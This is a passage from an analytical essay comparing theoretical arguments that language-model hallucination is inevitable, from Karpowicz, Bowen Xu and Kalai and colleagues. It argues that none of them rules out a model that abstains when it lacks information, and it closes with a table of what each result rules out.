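Hallucination here means excess confidence, and the answer may still be true. In one version of the theorem, the excess arises because a transformer adds up the scores from its components before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two components each favour "Seattle" over "Paris" with a probability of 88%. Adding their scores gives "Seattle" a probability of 98%, higher than for either component alone. But two independent witnesses who are each 88% reliable justify 98% confidence if they agree and the cities were equally likely beforehand. The extra confidence is unjustified only if the components rely on the same evidence, and the proof works without showing that they do. Karpowicz also notes that the size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into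 components.

The paper's example shows that a model can avoid false statements despite the theorem. A user asks about the result of talks between two countries. The model has information that they were negotiating a trade agreement but none about the outcome. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or it could mention the negotiations and say it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz regards the second reply as a compromise too, because it may irritate the user, but it contains no hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word. For a deployed system, the theorem describes a trade-off between satisfying and cautious answers, and a developer can choose caution.

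Bowen Xu argues that hallucination is inevitable because experience is limited. A Type I hallucination contradicts the training data, and a developer can in principle correct it. A Type II hallucination occurs when a model generalizes wrongly to a case that the data did not cover. In an "open world", where tasks are unlimited and the future may differ from the past, no finite experience guarantees that a generalization will hold. Xu's example, a later version of one by Bertrand Russell, is a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that this will continue, but is then slaughtered. A separate hallucination detector would not remove the problem, because it also has to generalize to new cases.

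It is plausible that correctness cannot be guaranteed, but that is a weaker claim than that error is inevitable. A generalization can be unproven and still be right every time anyone uses it, as with the rules of addition. The definition is also broad enough to count the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe as a Type II error, although most people would call that a mistaken theory. Yet it does not count outdated facts as hallucinations.

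Abstention is the harder problem for this argument. Bowen Xu rejects abstention as a general cure because an intelligent machine that has learned that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 instead of answering "I don't know". That is a reasonable requirement for arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that the machine must also guess a stranger's birthday, which it cannot infer from any rule. A chatbot could generalize where it has a reliable pattern and decline to answer elsewhere. It would sometimes misjudge which case it was in, so the argument does give a reason to expect some errors from any system that answers new questions.

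### What each result rules out

The results differ most in how they treat a model that abstains:

| Result | What counts as an error | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton bound (Kalai and colleagues) | A false statement | Zero errors, if the model stays calibrated to its training text and many facts appear only once |
| Multiple-choice bound (Kalai and colleagues) | A wrong choice | Zero errors without abstention, if the model is too simple for the task |
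| Open-world argument (Bowen Xu) | A false generalization or a fact misremembered from training | A guarantee of zero errors without abstention |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues, Suzuki and colleagues) | Any output outside the accepted answer or answers | Answering everything correctly, whatever the truth may be |
| Auction theorem (Karpowicz) | Confidence beyond what the components supplied | Having all four ideal properties when components compete over a fact |

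Only the singleton bound implies that a model must make some false statements even when it may abstain, and it does so for models that abstain about as often as their training text does. None of the results implies this for a post-trained model that is free to decline. No system can answer every question correctly, but showing this doesn't require a diagonal argument, because some people's birthdays are not recorded anywhere that a model or a search engine could find them.
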